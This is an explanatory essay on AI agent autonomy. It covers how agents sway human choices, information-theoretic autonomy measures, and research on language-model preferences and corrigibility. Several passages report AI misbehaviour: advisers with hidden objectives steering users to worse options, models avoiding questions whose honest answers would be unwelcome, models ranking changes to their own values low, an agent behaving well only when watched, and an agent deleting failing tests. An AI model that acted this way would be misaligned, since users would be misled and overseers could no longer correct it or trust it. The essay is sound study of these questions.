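In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), twenty professionals with varying experience of data science used the same agent on a hiring test from a large US company. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts completed less of the test but more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output.

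The two results are compatible because an expert who checks an agent's work can find an invalid solution, but there was no error to find in the choice between yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost. To notice the agent's influence on such a choice, the expert has to think of the option the agent didn't recommend.

### How far the trial generalises

The instruction to argue for one side is the biggest difference from ordinary use. Cornelißen quotes the researchers attributing the agent's influence to "making the case for only one option", and reports that the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other. An agent that set out both sides would probably have less influence. The 72 points therefore estimate how far people follow a one-sided agent, and the trial doesn't show how one-sided an agent usually is.

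Agents have preferences even when none are assigned. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning any, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If many analysts use the same model, it may push them all in the same direction, which the researchers warn could create a false consensus. For example, suppose analysts working alone would split evenly on each of the four decisions. About 1 in 16 would then make any particular set of four choices. If every agent favoured the same set and people followed it 86% of the time on each decision, about 55% (0.86⁴) would make all four choices. A reader comparing their reports might mistake this for independent agreement among experts.

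The task was also artificial. The data were synthetic, no real farmer stood to gain or lose, and the participants knew the statistical methods but not farming. Someone who had worked at the cooperative for ten years might have had firm views on how to measure productivity. The researchers deliberately chose decisions with two defensible options. People would presumably resist a bad suggestion more often, so the results don't extend to decisions where one option is plainly wrong.

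The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had begun. Registering a plan in advance stops researchers from choosing an analysis because it gives a striking result. The delay matters little for the 72-point effect, which is large and comes from a simple comparison between randomly assigned groups. It would matter more for an argument based on the 17-point effect.

Another 11 analysts did the task without AI. Six of them made serious errors of method or code, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent. The group's median time was 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those who used the agent. These 11 people had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill or habits, and the comparison doesn't establish that the agent's help is worth its influence. It also has no bearing on the 72 points, which came entirely from people who used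 the agent.

### Following good advice

One could reply that people who take good advice still make their own decisions. A patient who accepts a doctor's recommendation has decided to have the treatment, even if they would have chosen differently had the doctor recommended something else. A competent doctor's opinion is a good reason to change one's mind. On this view, a large counterfactual effect may only show that people respond sensibly to a knowledgeable adviser.

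The coin flips weaken this reply. A doctor's recommendation is useful because it depends on what is wrong with the patient, but the agent's lean didn't depend on anything about Greenfields. If participants had weighed the arguments on their merits, they should have tended towards the option with the better case, whichever one the agent favoured. Instead, they found the same arguments persuasive mostly when the agent made them.

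The reply is partly right. The participants didn't know about the coin, and trusting an agent that is usually well informed may have been reasonable. Since both options were defensible, someone with no strong preference could also accept the agent's choice to save time, and people are entitled to delegate in this way. But the four choices could change what the board heard, and a board that reads an analyst's name on a report is likely to assume that the analyst made those choices.

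The defence also depends on people rejecting bad advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a trial in which Sabour, Liu and colleagues tested this with 233 people making everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with a fight with a friend. Each decision had four options, one of which was designed to be the best. Some participants consulted a neutral AI adviser, and others consulted one with a hidden objective to promote a worse option.

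The misaligned advisers shifted preferences towards the worse option by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. In the financial scenarios, between 79% and 87% of participants still called the advisers helpful. The choices were hypothetical, the participants weren't acting as experts, and a few noticed possible ulterior motives. Even so, the results weaken the assumption that people follow an AI adviser only when its advice is good.

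### What an approval proves

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Each approval shows that the user had a chance to block the action and didn't. Whether the user also chose the action depends on what would have happened if the agent had proposed something else.

Suppose an agent can fix a bug in two ways, A or B, and if a person refuses one, the agent always uses the other. The figures below are invented.

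| | User who approves nearly anything | User who strongly prefers A |
|---|---|---|
| Approves A when the agent proposes it | 97% | 97% |
| Approves B when the agent proposes it | 97% | 10% |
| A happens when the agent proposes A | 97% | 97% |
| A happens when the agent proposes B | 3% | 90% |
| Agent's influence | 94 points | 7 points |

If an agent always proposes A, two users can both have an approval rate of 97% even though one has left the choice almost entirely to the agent and the other would get A nearly every time whatever the agent proposed. More data on approvals of A would not distinguish them.

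Users reject Claude Code's plans far more often than its permission prompts, but rejecting a plan doesn't prove that the user chose independently. The agent usually writes the replacement too, so a user who accepts it has vetoed one plan but still chosen between options the agent supplied.

A permission prompt may also come too late or concern the wrong thing. In the Greenfields task, the agent might have asked to run a script that calculated yield per hectare. An analyst could have read every line and approved the script as safe and correct without considering whether yield per hectare was the right measure. The agent would have chosen the measure despite the analyst's careful review.

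The researchers suggest that agents could give the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's view before offering their own. Asking first would at least record the user's initial view, but it probably wouldn't be enough by itself, given the 60% who switched sides. Presenting both cases addresses the one-sidedness directly, though an agent could still favour one option through its wording or the order it lists them in.

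A company could test this without giving its agents hidden opinions. It could tell staff that the software sometimes varies its suggested default for research, then have the software randomly choose which of two acceptable options to list first as the default. If people chose an option far more often when it was the default, the default would be determining many of their decisions. The test would work only for choices the company had identified beforehand, and many important choices in an analysis are ones nobody thought to list.

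## Measuring how far behaviour is determined from outside

Herdagdelen and colleagues used coin flips to measure how far an agent's opinion determined a person's choice. Researchers in artificial life, a field that simulates lifelike systems, ask a related question about how far an agent's surroundings determine its behaviour and how far its own state does. Most of their measures require only some information theory and a record of what the agent and its surroundings did, and none use levels, approvals or lists of decisions.

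### Uncertainty in bits

Entropy measures uncertainty. If an agent buys laptop brand A in half of its orders and brand B in the other half, someone trying to guess the next order faces one bit of uncertainty, the same as for a fair coin. If the agent buys brand A 90% of the time, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits, and if it always buys brand A, there is none. For a variable *X* whose values have probabilities *p*(*x*), the entropy is

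*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*).

The conditional entropy *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the average uncertainty about *X* that remains for someone who knows *Y*. Mutual information is the difference that knowing *Y* makes:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*).

Suppose the office manager asks for each of the two brands equally often, and the agent obeys 90% of the time whichever brand the manager names. Knowing the instruction cuts the uncertainty about the purchase from 1 bit to 0.47, so the mutual information between instruction and purchase is 0.53 bits.

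Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy: An information theoretic perspective*, built a measure of autonomy from these quantities. It starts with the uncertainty about the agent's next state for someone who knows the recent history of its environment, then subtracts the uncertainty that remains for someone who also knows the agent's present state. Writing *S*ₙ for the agent's state at step *n* and *E* for the environment's history up to that step, the measure is

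*A* = *H*(*S*ₙ₊₁ | *E*) − *H*(*S*ₙ₊₁ | *E*, *S*ₙ).

The score is high only if the agent's surroundings do not determine its next state but its present state does. This can be illustrated with three devices that each store a single bit and receive a stream of random input bits.

| How the device sets its next bit | Uncertainty given the input | Uncertainty given the input and its own bit | *A* |
|---|---|---|---|
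| Copies the input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flips a coin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reverses its stored bit | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The input fully determines what the first device does. The second device's own state doesn't help predict its behaviour, because nothing determines it. The third device scores 1 bit, the highest possible score for a one-bit device, if its starting bit is random and independent of the input. If an observer knew the starting bit and how many steps had passed, they could predict the next bit without looking at the device, and the score would be 0.

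The third device is little more than a metronome and chooses nothing, so a high score isn't enough for decision autonomy. It isn't necessary either. An agent that bought the same brand whatever anyone told it would score 0 for choice of brand, like the device that copies its input, because its purchases would never vary and there would be no uncertainty to explain.

### Memory and stored mistakes

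The measure sensibly excludes new random outcomes from a system's score, but it counts earlier ones that the system has stored. A device that flips a coin once and keeps the result forever scores 1 bit, because the device's own state predicts the bit and the environment's history doesn't. Similarly, an office agent could misread a budget of €5,000 as €50,000 and use the wrong figure for the rest of the job. Its later actions would depend more on its own state than on its instructions, so the mistake would raise its score. Even Sanchis, who requires some randomness for autonomy, holds that an agent choosing purely at random would not be autonomous, because it would lack rationality.

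The measure also depends heavily on how far back the environment's history goes. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, calculated it for 97 small neural networks that had evolved in simulation to follow a path with symbols at the turns. In one version of the task, the symbols for left and right never changed. In two others, their meanings varied between trials, so a network could do well by working out which symbol meant left and remembering it. When the history was the last four steps of input, scores were near 0 in the first version and around 1 bit in the other two.

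That bit is probably the remembered meaning of the symbols, which came from the environment. If the history were long enough to include the moment when the network learned the meaning, the score might fall to zero. Albantakis warns that with a long enough history the measure may capture only random noise inside the system. Bertschinger (2009) also reports that autonomy and memory are closely related.

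The same difficulty would arise in an office if a manager told an agent on Monday never to use a certain shop, and the agent refused to order from it on Friday. Friday's messages alone wouldn't predict the refusal, so the agent would look autonomous if the history covered only Friday and obedient if it went back to Monday. The longer history is the right one for questions about human control. For questions about how an agent works, Albantakis reasonably argues that memory shouldn't be discounted altogether, since it does free an agent from its immediate surroundings.

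### Influence in both directions

Agents also change their surroundings, which makes the record harder to interpret. Suppose the bit-reversing device controls a lamp so that the lamp always matches its bit. The lamp's history is then a copy of the device's own behaviour. Anyone who knows that history can predict the next bit, so *A* falls from 1 to 0 although the device works as before. For an agent with full control over its environment, Bertschinger and colleagues therefore leave the environment out and use the mutual information between successive states, *I*(*S*ₙ₊₁; *S*ₙ), which is 1 bit for this device.

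But the lamp might blink by itself, with the device following it. The record would look identical, and 1 bit would be the wrong answer. Telling the two cases apart would require changing the device's bit by hand and seeing whether the next bit changed too. Bertschinger and colleagues define a causal version of their measure for systems whose interactions the researcher knows. Among the path-following networks, the ordinary scores hardly varied within each version of the task, so they depended more on the task than on the network. The causal scores varied considerably, even though every network completed its paths.

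In some systems, neither the agent nor its environment determines the agent's next state alone. For example, if a device reverses its stored bit only when its input is 1, its next bit is fully predictable from the stored bit and the input together, but unpredictable from either one separately. The device scores 1 bit on *A* and 0 on the version that leaves out the environment. To handle such cases, Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent’s Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, split the information about the agent's next state into four parts: what comes only from the agent's present state, only from the environment, from either one, and only from the two together. They suspect that the first part may be the best measure of autonomy, but leave the question open.

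The researchers tested the measures on small agents trained by trial and error. One agent had to reproduce a repeating pattern of three symbols, which they hid from it some of the time. When they hid the pattern more often, a larger share of the information about the agent's next state was available only if its present state was known. But the autonomy score measured in bits fell, because the total amount of information fell. Someone who saw only one of these figures could draw the wrong conclusion.

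Another agent collected food on a grid, and its state was defined as the corner it was heading for. In one setting, the best strategy was always to go after the food. Training made the agent more successful but less autonomous, because once it had learned this strategy, the location of the food determined where it went and the part unique to its own state was zero.

### Predicting an agent from its own past

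Anil Seth's measure replaces entropy with prediction errors. It adapts Granger causality, an idea from statistics in which one variable causes another to the extent that it helps to predict it. Seth (2007), in *Measuring autonomy by multivariate autoregressive modelling*, calls a system autonomous if its own past improves predictions of its future beyond what external variables can provide. Seth (2010), in *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality*, develops this into a practical measure, G-autonomy:

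G-autonomy = ln(error variance using external variables only / error variance using the system's own past as well).

In an invented example, a model predicts an agent's weekly spending from the budgets its manager sets, and the variance of its errors is 400. If adding the agent's past spending to the model reduces the variance to 100, G-autonomy is ln(400/100) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. If adding past spending doesn't reduce the variance, G-autonomy is ln 1 = 0.

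The method needs only a regression, which is easier to estimate than a full set of probabilities. Barnett, Barrett and Seth show in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* that Granger causality matches an information-based measure when the variables follow a normal distribution. With other distributions, the two approaches can disagree. For example, a linear regression would find no pattern in the device that reverses its bit only when the input is 1, so that device would have no G-autonomy.

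An agent's past can also predict its behaviour well because the model leaves something out. If the manager set up a monthly order a year ago, past spending will predict future spending well, and the agent will seem self-determined even though it is following an old instruction.

In Seth's simulation of predators and prey, evolutionary adaptation raised G-autonomy. The food-collecting agent's own state, by contrast, mattered less to its behaviour as the agent improved. How these measures change as an agent gets better at a task seems to depend on whether the task rewards reacting to the surroundings.

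### Empowerment

Empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, concerns influence from the agent on the world. Ingel and colleagues describe it as the maximum amount of information that an agent could transmit through its actions into what it senses later. If *a* is the agent's action and *o* is a later observation, then

empowerment = the largest *I*(*a*; *o*) that any way of choosing actions could produce.

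When every action reliably leads to a different observation, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions. An agent that can see its position on a grid and can move in four directions or stay put has an empowerment of log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits over one step. In a corner, where it can only stay or move in two directions, its empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits.

Empowerment measures control over the world, not independence from people. A coding agent that can edit any file has high empowerment even if it follows every order, while a calculator that runs unattended all night has very little, despite its high action autonomy. Empowerment is therefore closer to what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call efficacy. Supervision affects it only by changing what the agent can bring about. A user who refuses most edits lowers the agent's empowerment, and one who approves everything leaves it unchanged.

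The two properties can still be connected. Ingel and colleagues report an argument by Bertschinger's group that maximising the information between an agent's actions and its later input can reduce the information flowing from the environment into the agent to almost nothing. This is because an agent that controls everything it senses has little left to react to.

### Distance from human behaviour

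Pittman (2024), in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, proposes a measure for observers who know nothing about a system's design or goals, such as someone who encounters an unfamiliar vehicle. The observer uses edit distance to compare the system's actions with those in a table of recorded human behaviour. Basic edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. A larger distance counts as more autonomy. Scores below 2 correspond to level 1 on a five-level scale, scores from 2.0 to 2.9 to level 2, and so on.

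In the repair of auth.ts, the sequences might be:

- person: test, read, edit, test
- agent: test, read, edit, edit, edit, test

Two insertions turn the first into the second, so the distance is 2 and the agent is at level 2 or above. But the agent may have made the extra edits only because it got the first one wrong. An unsupervised agent that worked exactly as a person would have a distance of 0 and be at level 1. By the same logic, a remote-controlled car with an erratic human driver could rank above a driverless car that drives normally.

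Pittman's algorithm also ignores any action that isn't in the human table, and computes a distance only if the person and the agent used the same set of actions. If the agent deleted the failing tests and the table had no entry for that, the deletion wouldn't count. The proposal is theoretical, with no data, and measures how unusual behaviour is more than who controls it.

### Applying the measures to language models

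Bertschinger and colleagues tested their measure on simple automata, including moving patterns in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Seth used simulated animals. Albantakis used small neural networks, as did Ingel and colleagues. None of them tested a language model. Applying the measures to one would require deciding where the agent ends and its environment begins.

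Everything that changes during a session, including the user's instructions and the model's own earlier messages, reaches the model through the prompt. If the whole prompt counts as environment, the agent has no changing state of its own, so *A* is 0 for every such agent. The model's trained weights don't raise *A*, because they stay constant during a session and a constant has no entropy. If the model's earlier messages and notes count as its state, the same session can get a positive score. Bertschinger and colleagues warn that the division between system and environment only seems unproblematic.

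The measures also don't distinguish people from the rest of an agent's surroundings. They count a change of plan as a response to input whether it follows a failed test or a user's objection. A researcher interested in human control would need to separate people's messages from everything else in the prompt, including older instructions that the agent has copied into its notes.

Mutual information is also hard to estimate for agents that follow prompts. Ingel and colleagues sorted their pattern-following agent's memory into 15 possible values and estimated the probabilities from 600 time steps. A prompt can take far more forms than any log could cover, so a researcher would have to reduce an agent's behaviour to a few choices. For the laptop purchase, the researcher could randomly vary which brand the instructions name, run the agent many times and calculate the mutual information between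 instruction and purchase. A result of 0.53 bits, as in the invented example, would mean that the instructions accounted for about half of the uncertainty about which brand the agent buys. The rest could be due to random error or to the agent's preference for one brand. If nearly all the purchases that went against the instructions were of brand A, random error would be an unlikely explanation, but the test still wouldn't show where the preference for brand A came from.

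## Goals and preferences of the agent's own

An agent that buys brand A regardless of its instructions has a preference, at least in the thin sense that it is disposed to choose one thing over another. An agent can have a preference in this sense without feeling anything. Whether the preference is also the agent's own might depend on where it came from, whether the agent endorses it, or who can change it.

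Two cases help to compare these answers. In one, a language model acquires during training a preference for brand A that nobody intended. In the other, an office closes and its staff forget about the purchasing agent, which keeps running on a prepaid server and orders toner every month with a working credit card.

### Goals that the agent generates

In *Agency and Autonomy*, Luck and d'Inverno (1995) define an agent as an object with goals and an autonomous agent as an agent with motivations. In later work with Munroe, they use greed to explain the difference. Greed is not a goal, because it doesn't specify anything to bring about, but it may lead someone to form the goal of robbing a bank. Agents can adopt goals from one another, but some agent must first generate the goal, and for Luck and colleagues this is an autonomous agent acting on its own motivations. Such an agent can still adopt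 another agent's goal to further its own ends, and needing help doesn't make it less autonomous.

On this account, the forgotten purchasing agent isn't autonomous, because the office gave it the goal of ordering toner and it hasn't generated a new one since. Most current AI systems are similar. According to *Agency in Humans and AI*, operators mostly set the end goals and leave the systems to form sub-goals and plans, whereas people and other natural agents also revise their end goals.

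The trained model is a harder case. Its preference for brand A works like a motivation, since it could lead the model to form the goal of finding a shop that stocks the brand. Luck and colleagues regard motivations as innate, so the model could count as autonomous. But then a model whose developer was paid to train it to favour brand A could also count as autonomous. A defender of the account could reply that people's hunger is their own even though it came from evolution. However, the developer instilled the preference for money, and evolution has no such purpose. The account explains where goals come from but not what makes the motivations behind them the agent's own.

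van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, set a stricter condition. What an agent does must relate to what it has experienced and learned as an individual. A single-celled organism fails this condition because its reaction to light seems to depend entirely on the dispositions of its kind. By the same reasoning, a preference shared by every copy of a model belongs to the kind, while one that a particular agent formed after several brand B laptops broke might be its own.

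Even so, other people can shape an individual's history. For example, a salesperson could fill the agent's memory with false reports of broken laptops. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil would presumably exclude this case, because they adopt a definition of authentic actions as free from "external manipulative or distorting influences". Applying that definition to a trained model would require deciding which parts of its training were distorting.

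### Preferences that the agent endorses

Harry Frankfurt argued in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) that people have desires about their desires. An addict who craves a drug may wish the craving would go away or be content with it, and only the contented addict identifies with the desire. Gerald Dworkin, also writing about persons, defined autonomy in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988) as the capacity to reflect critically on one's preferences and to accept them or try to change them.

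Their approach explains how people can own values they got from their parents. But it isn't obvious what makes the higher-order desire one's own. Requiring an even higher-order desire to endorse it leads to a regress. Conditioning can also produce both a preference and the endorsement of it, so Dworkin required the reflection itself to be free of manipulation.

If asked about brand A, the trained model might disown its preference as something it had picked up from advertisements. On this account, the preference would then not be its own, even if the model kept buying the brand. If the model instead approved of the preference, its training would have shaped that approval too, so the worry about conditioning would remain. The closure of the office makes no difference in the case of the forgotten agent, because the account depends on whether the agent can reflect on ordering toner, and the closure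 doesn't give it that ability.

### Preferences that nobody else has authority over

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) classifies agents by who has authority over them. An agent is "delegated" if someone holds a mandate over it, meaning a record of what it may do on that person's behalf, which the person can revoke. An agent with no mandate is autonomous, whether it set its own goals or got them from its training or from a previous owner who gave up all authority over them. A driverless car is delegated if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip, while a program that learns a game by playing against itself is autonomous.

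The trained model is delegated when it works for an office, even though it has an unintended preference for brand A. With the same preference, it would be autonomous if it worked for nobody.

Whether the forgotten agent is delegated or autonomous depends on whether anyone still has authority over it. If the former manager could still cancel the orders, the agent is still delegated, although nobody is supervising it. If the company has dissolved and nobody inherited the right to instruct the agent, it has become autonomous, even though it still orders the same toner. If someone has the right but has lost the password, the agent is probably still delegated, because Ferreira separates authority over an agent from the practical power to stop it. A simple reordering script would be neither delegated nor autonomous, because Ferreira also requires an agent to have standing intentions, judge what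 matters in a situation and revise its behaviour in response to feedback.

This classification helps decide who is answerable for an agent. Ferreira also wants every agent, including autonomous ones, to have an identifiable owner with effective power to shut it down. But authority is a poor test of preference autonomy, which concerns where goals and standards come from. The toner order came from the office, so it didn't become the agent's own goal when the office closed.

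### Rigidity, independence and persistence

An agent's behaviour is easier to measure than whether its goals and preferences are its own. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* names three dimensions of agency. Preference rigidity is consistency across tasks. Independent operation is how far a system proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of repeatedly asking for clarification. Goal persistence is how well it keeps pursuing a goal by changing its strategy when the first approach fails.

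Independent operation is mostly action autonomy, with some decision autonomy when the assumptions determine a choice. An agent can show goal persistence while pursuing only someone else's goal, as when it tries four shops to find the laptop its manager wanted. Persistence would be more relevant to preference autonomy if the agent kept looking after the manager told it to stop. The definition mentions only "obstacles", so a test would need to score continuing after a shop has sold out separately from continuing after an order to stop.

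The paper proposes measuring all three dimensions from a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Researchers would train the probes on multi-step scenarios for each dimension, presumably including some in which an agent sticks to its preferences and others in which it adapts.

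A second set of probes would control the behaviour. If *h* is the list of activations at some layer and *v* is the direction associated with, say, rigidity, the software would replace *h* with

*h* + *αv*.

A controller would adjust *α* until the measured score matched the setting of an "agency slider", which runs from −1 to 1. The idea comes from earlier work in which researchers identified and altered a chatbot's internal representation of its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

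Reading activations could reveal that an agent behaves well only because someone is watching. But the paper reports no experiments, and a probe trained to detect rigidity might instead detect something that accompanies it, such as a stubborn tone. If the sliders worked, a developer could use one to make an agent's preferences more rigid, so a high rigidity score could result from the developer's choice.

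### Fitting a utility function to choices

Other researchers study the choices a model makes. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each model which outcome it preferred and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

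They then fitted a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the model prefers it. Because the choices vary, each outcome *x* gets an average utility *μ*(*x*) and a variance *σ*²(*x*). The predicted chance that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)) ),

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. For example, suppose three outcomes have average utilities of 1, 0 and −1, each with a variance of 0.5. The model should choose the first over the second 84% of the time, the second over the third 84% of the time, and the first over the third 98% of the time. Researchers can fit the function without asking about the last pair, then check whether the prediction holds.

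Mazeika and colleagues found that such predictions became more accurate as models got larger. Larger models' preferences also contained fewer cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%.

Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. The researchers calculated such exchange rates by fitting the utility of saving *N* lives in a country as *a* ln *N* + *b*. If *a* is the same for two countries, the exchange rate is e^((difference in *b*)/*a*).

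A large exchange rate doesn't require a strong preference. If *a* were 0.1 and the values of *b* differed by 0.23, the rate would be ten to one. With the variances used above, the model would favour one country only 59% of the time when the numbers of lives were equal, and would choose saving ten lives over one in the same country only 59% of the time. The rate would therefore mostly reflect how little the number of lives affected the model's choices. This makes an exchange rate hard to interpret without the choice probabilities behind it.

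### Do the preferences survive a change of question?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked five models survey questions about values and changed only the presentation, by reversing the order of the answers or asking for a number instead of the full text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human survey data. They also report that the main findings of Mazeika and colleagues didn't replicate when a model could say it was indifferent.

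Mazeika and colleagues averaged each model's answers over both orders of the options, so that a habit of answering "A" wouldn't favour either outcome. But a model with that habit would look indifferent between any two options. Averaging also can't show whether a model would have declined to choose.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models' preferences stay coherent as an option improves in *Incoherent Values?*. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable. In an invented example, the versions might run from slowing an endangered species' decline to restoring it throughout its former range. The researchers had models choose between each version and the same 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times per pair. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one against the same alternative. The table shows how often models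 passed this test across all seven versions.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The 16 configurations averaged 59.5%. The largest GPT-5.4 model did worse than Mini with or without reasoning, so coherence didn't always increase with size. Reasoning helped every GPT-5.4 model but made GLM-4.5 less consistent.

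The test is strict, because one small dip anywhere in the sequence counts as a failure. By a more lenient measure, choices followed the intended order to a statistically significant degree in 77% of the sequences. When the models compared the versions directly, they ranked them correctly about 97% of the time, so they understood which was better. The models seem to have real preferences overall, though the details are unreliable.

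The evidence is divided on whether models' preferences become more coherent with scale. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between tasks and found fewer cycles (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) in more capable models. When they excluded models that strongly favoured the first or second option listed, the correlation between capability and cycles weakened only from −0.67 to −0.60 on one set of questions. On a set of professional tasks, it weakened to −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of 13 models. Some of the apparent gain in coherence may therefore come from capable models being less affected by the order of the options.

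### Acting on preferences unasked

A model's preferences about hypothetical outcomes can be stable yet make no difference to its work. Wang and colleagues tested something closer to ordinary behaviour by requiring each model to start on the task it chose. In one experiment, the model could choose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job. Models chose the shorter version more often for tedious jobs, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors, even when the jobs needed similar amounts of text.

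Models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. The estimated effect was −310 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings, which means that a model choosing between two otherwise equally attractive questions would pick the uncomfortable one about 14% of the time. An agent with this disposition could steer a conversation without disobeying anyone if the user left it a choice.

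The researchers also gave models free time, with no options to choose between. The models wrote 400 essays on topics of their choice, 84% of which another model labelled "contemplative". Their activities varied more when they had tools. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. Of these tests, this one comes closest to testing whether models act unasked, although they still acted because a prompt told them they had free time.

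In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. They first fitted utilities for seven models, and these predicted new choices with 94.4% accuracy on average. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would supposedly fund an outcome the model had ranked high or low.

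| Difference between the two prompts | How often judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| High-ranked instead of low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Direct appeal for effort instead of none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome instead of no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The judges, also language models, weren't shown which prompt had produced each text. An outcome the tested models preferred made no detectable difference to the quality of their work, although they could clearly do better when asked to. They may not have believed in the sponsor, but harmful outcomes lowered the quality of their work, so they weren't ignoring the stakes altogether.

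These results don't contradict those of Wang and colleagues. A model can favour some tasks when it has a choice, yet put no extra effort into bringing about the outcomes it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman describe similar findings by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and their refusals but had mixed or no effects on their task performance. An office agent, for example, might choose brand A whenever the manager doesn't specify a brand, but do nothing to persuade the office to buy more of it.

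### Keeping preferences against instructions

If the manager then says "buy brand B" and the agent does so, its preference for brand A was only a default that an instruction could override. A default still matters because instructions are usually incomplete, but it gives the agent much less independence than a preference it acts on even when told not to.

Mazeika and colleagues measured a related property, a model's willingness to accept changes to its values, which they call corrigibility. They took pairs of outcomes that a model ranked differently and, for each pair, described a future in which the model's preference had reversed. The severity of the reversal is the gap between the utilities the model originally assigned to the two outcomes. The corrigibility score is the correlation between severity and the utility the model assigns to that future. A strongly negative score means that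 the model assigns the lowest utility to futures in which its strongest preferences are reversed.

Scores fell as models got larger. Because the model ranks its own possible preferences, this measure is the closest of these to Frankfurt's desires about desires. But a model can dislike a described change without resisting it, and Mazeika and colleagues say their results don't indicate active resistance by present-day models. The finding that models don't do better work for outcomes they prefer is another reason not to infer resistance from a ranking.

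The task-choice experiments could provide a more direct test. Researchers could find out which task a model prefers, instruct it to do the other one, and record whether it complies, argues, switches tasks or does the work badly. They would need a comparison group instructed to do the preferred task, since a model can also fail at a tedious task because it lacks the skill.

### Consistent preferences that someone installed

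A preference can be stable and carry over to new decisions even if the model's makers trained it in. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) trained an open-source model to have a chosen level of risk aversion, and did this for two different levels. Their method for inferring preferences from choices accurately recovered both levels when tested on sets of options the model hadn't seen in training.

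Similarly, Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. The change reduced political bias and carried over to new scenarios. They also found that larger models have more similar utilities, and suggest that overlapping training data may be the cause. If so, the preferences came from the data rather than the individual model.

Wang and colleagues argue that many of the preferences they found are "emergent", because training objectives don't easily explain them. Companies have little reason to want a model that avoids tedious work, for instance. But a company can give a model a preference without intending to, as parents can pass on an accent. Wang and colleagues couldn't test which stage of training produced the preferences because they had no base models, which have had only the initial training on large amounts of text.

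Ajayi and colleagues included one base model, GLM-4.5's, which passed their strict test in only 10.1% of cases, compared with 79.5% for the fully trained version without reasoning. Later training may therefore have supplied much of the consistency. However, the researchers scored the base model from its probabilities instead of its answers. A curve that never falls also fitted both versions' choices about equally well, so many of the base model's failures may have been tiny dips.

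The measures support different conclusions about preference autonomy.

| Measure | What a high score would show | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Preference rigidity | The preference is stable across tasks | The developer trained it in or wrote it into the prompt |
| Independent operation | The agent seldom asks for clarification | It is following its user's standards |
| Goal persistence | The agent overcomes obstacles | The goal is its user's |
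| Accuracy of a fitted utility function | Choices fit a single ranking | The makers or the training data supplied the ranking |
| Consistent choice of tasks | The preference affects behaviour when instructions leave room | It is a default that one instruction would override |
| Opposition to value change (low corrigibility score) | The model ranks changes to its strong preferences low | Training taught it to give such answers |

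Tracing a preference to its source would take a different kind of experiment. Researchers could train several copies of one base model on different data and see which preferences changed. They could then give identical copies different working histories and see which preferences varied. If a brand preference appeared only in the copy whose brand B laptops had broken, it would come from that agent's own experience. None of these tests could support a stronger claim that a preference is the agent's own. Researchers would still want to check who chose the laptops, because that person could have influenced the preference.
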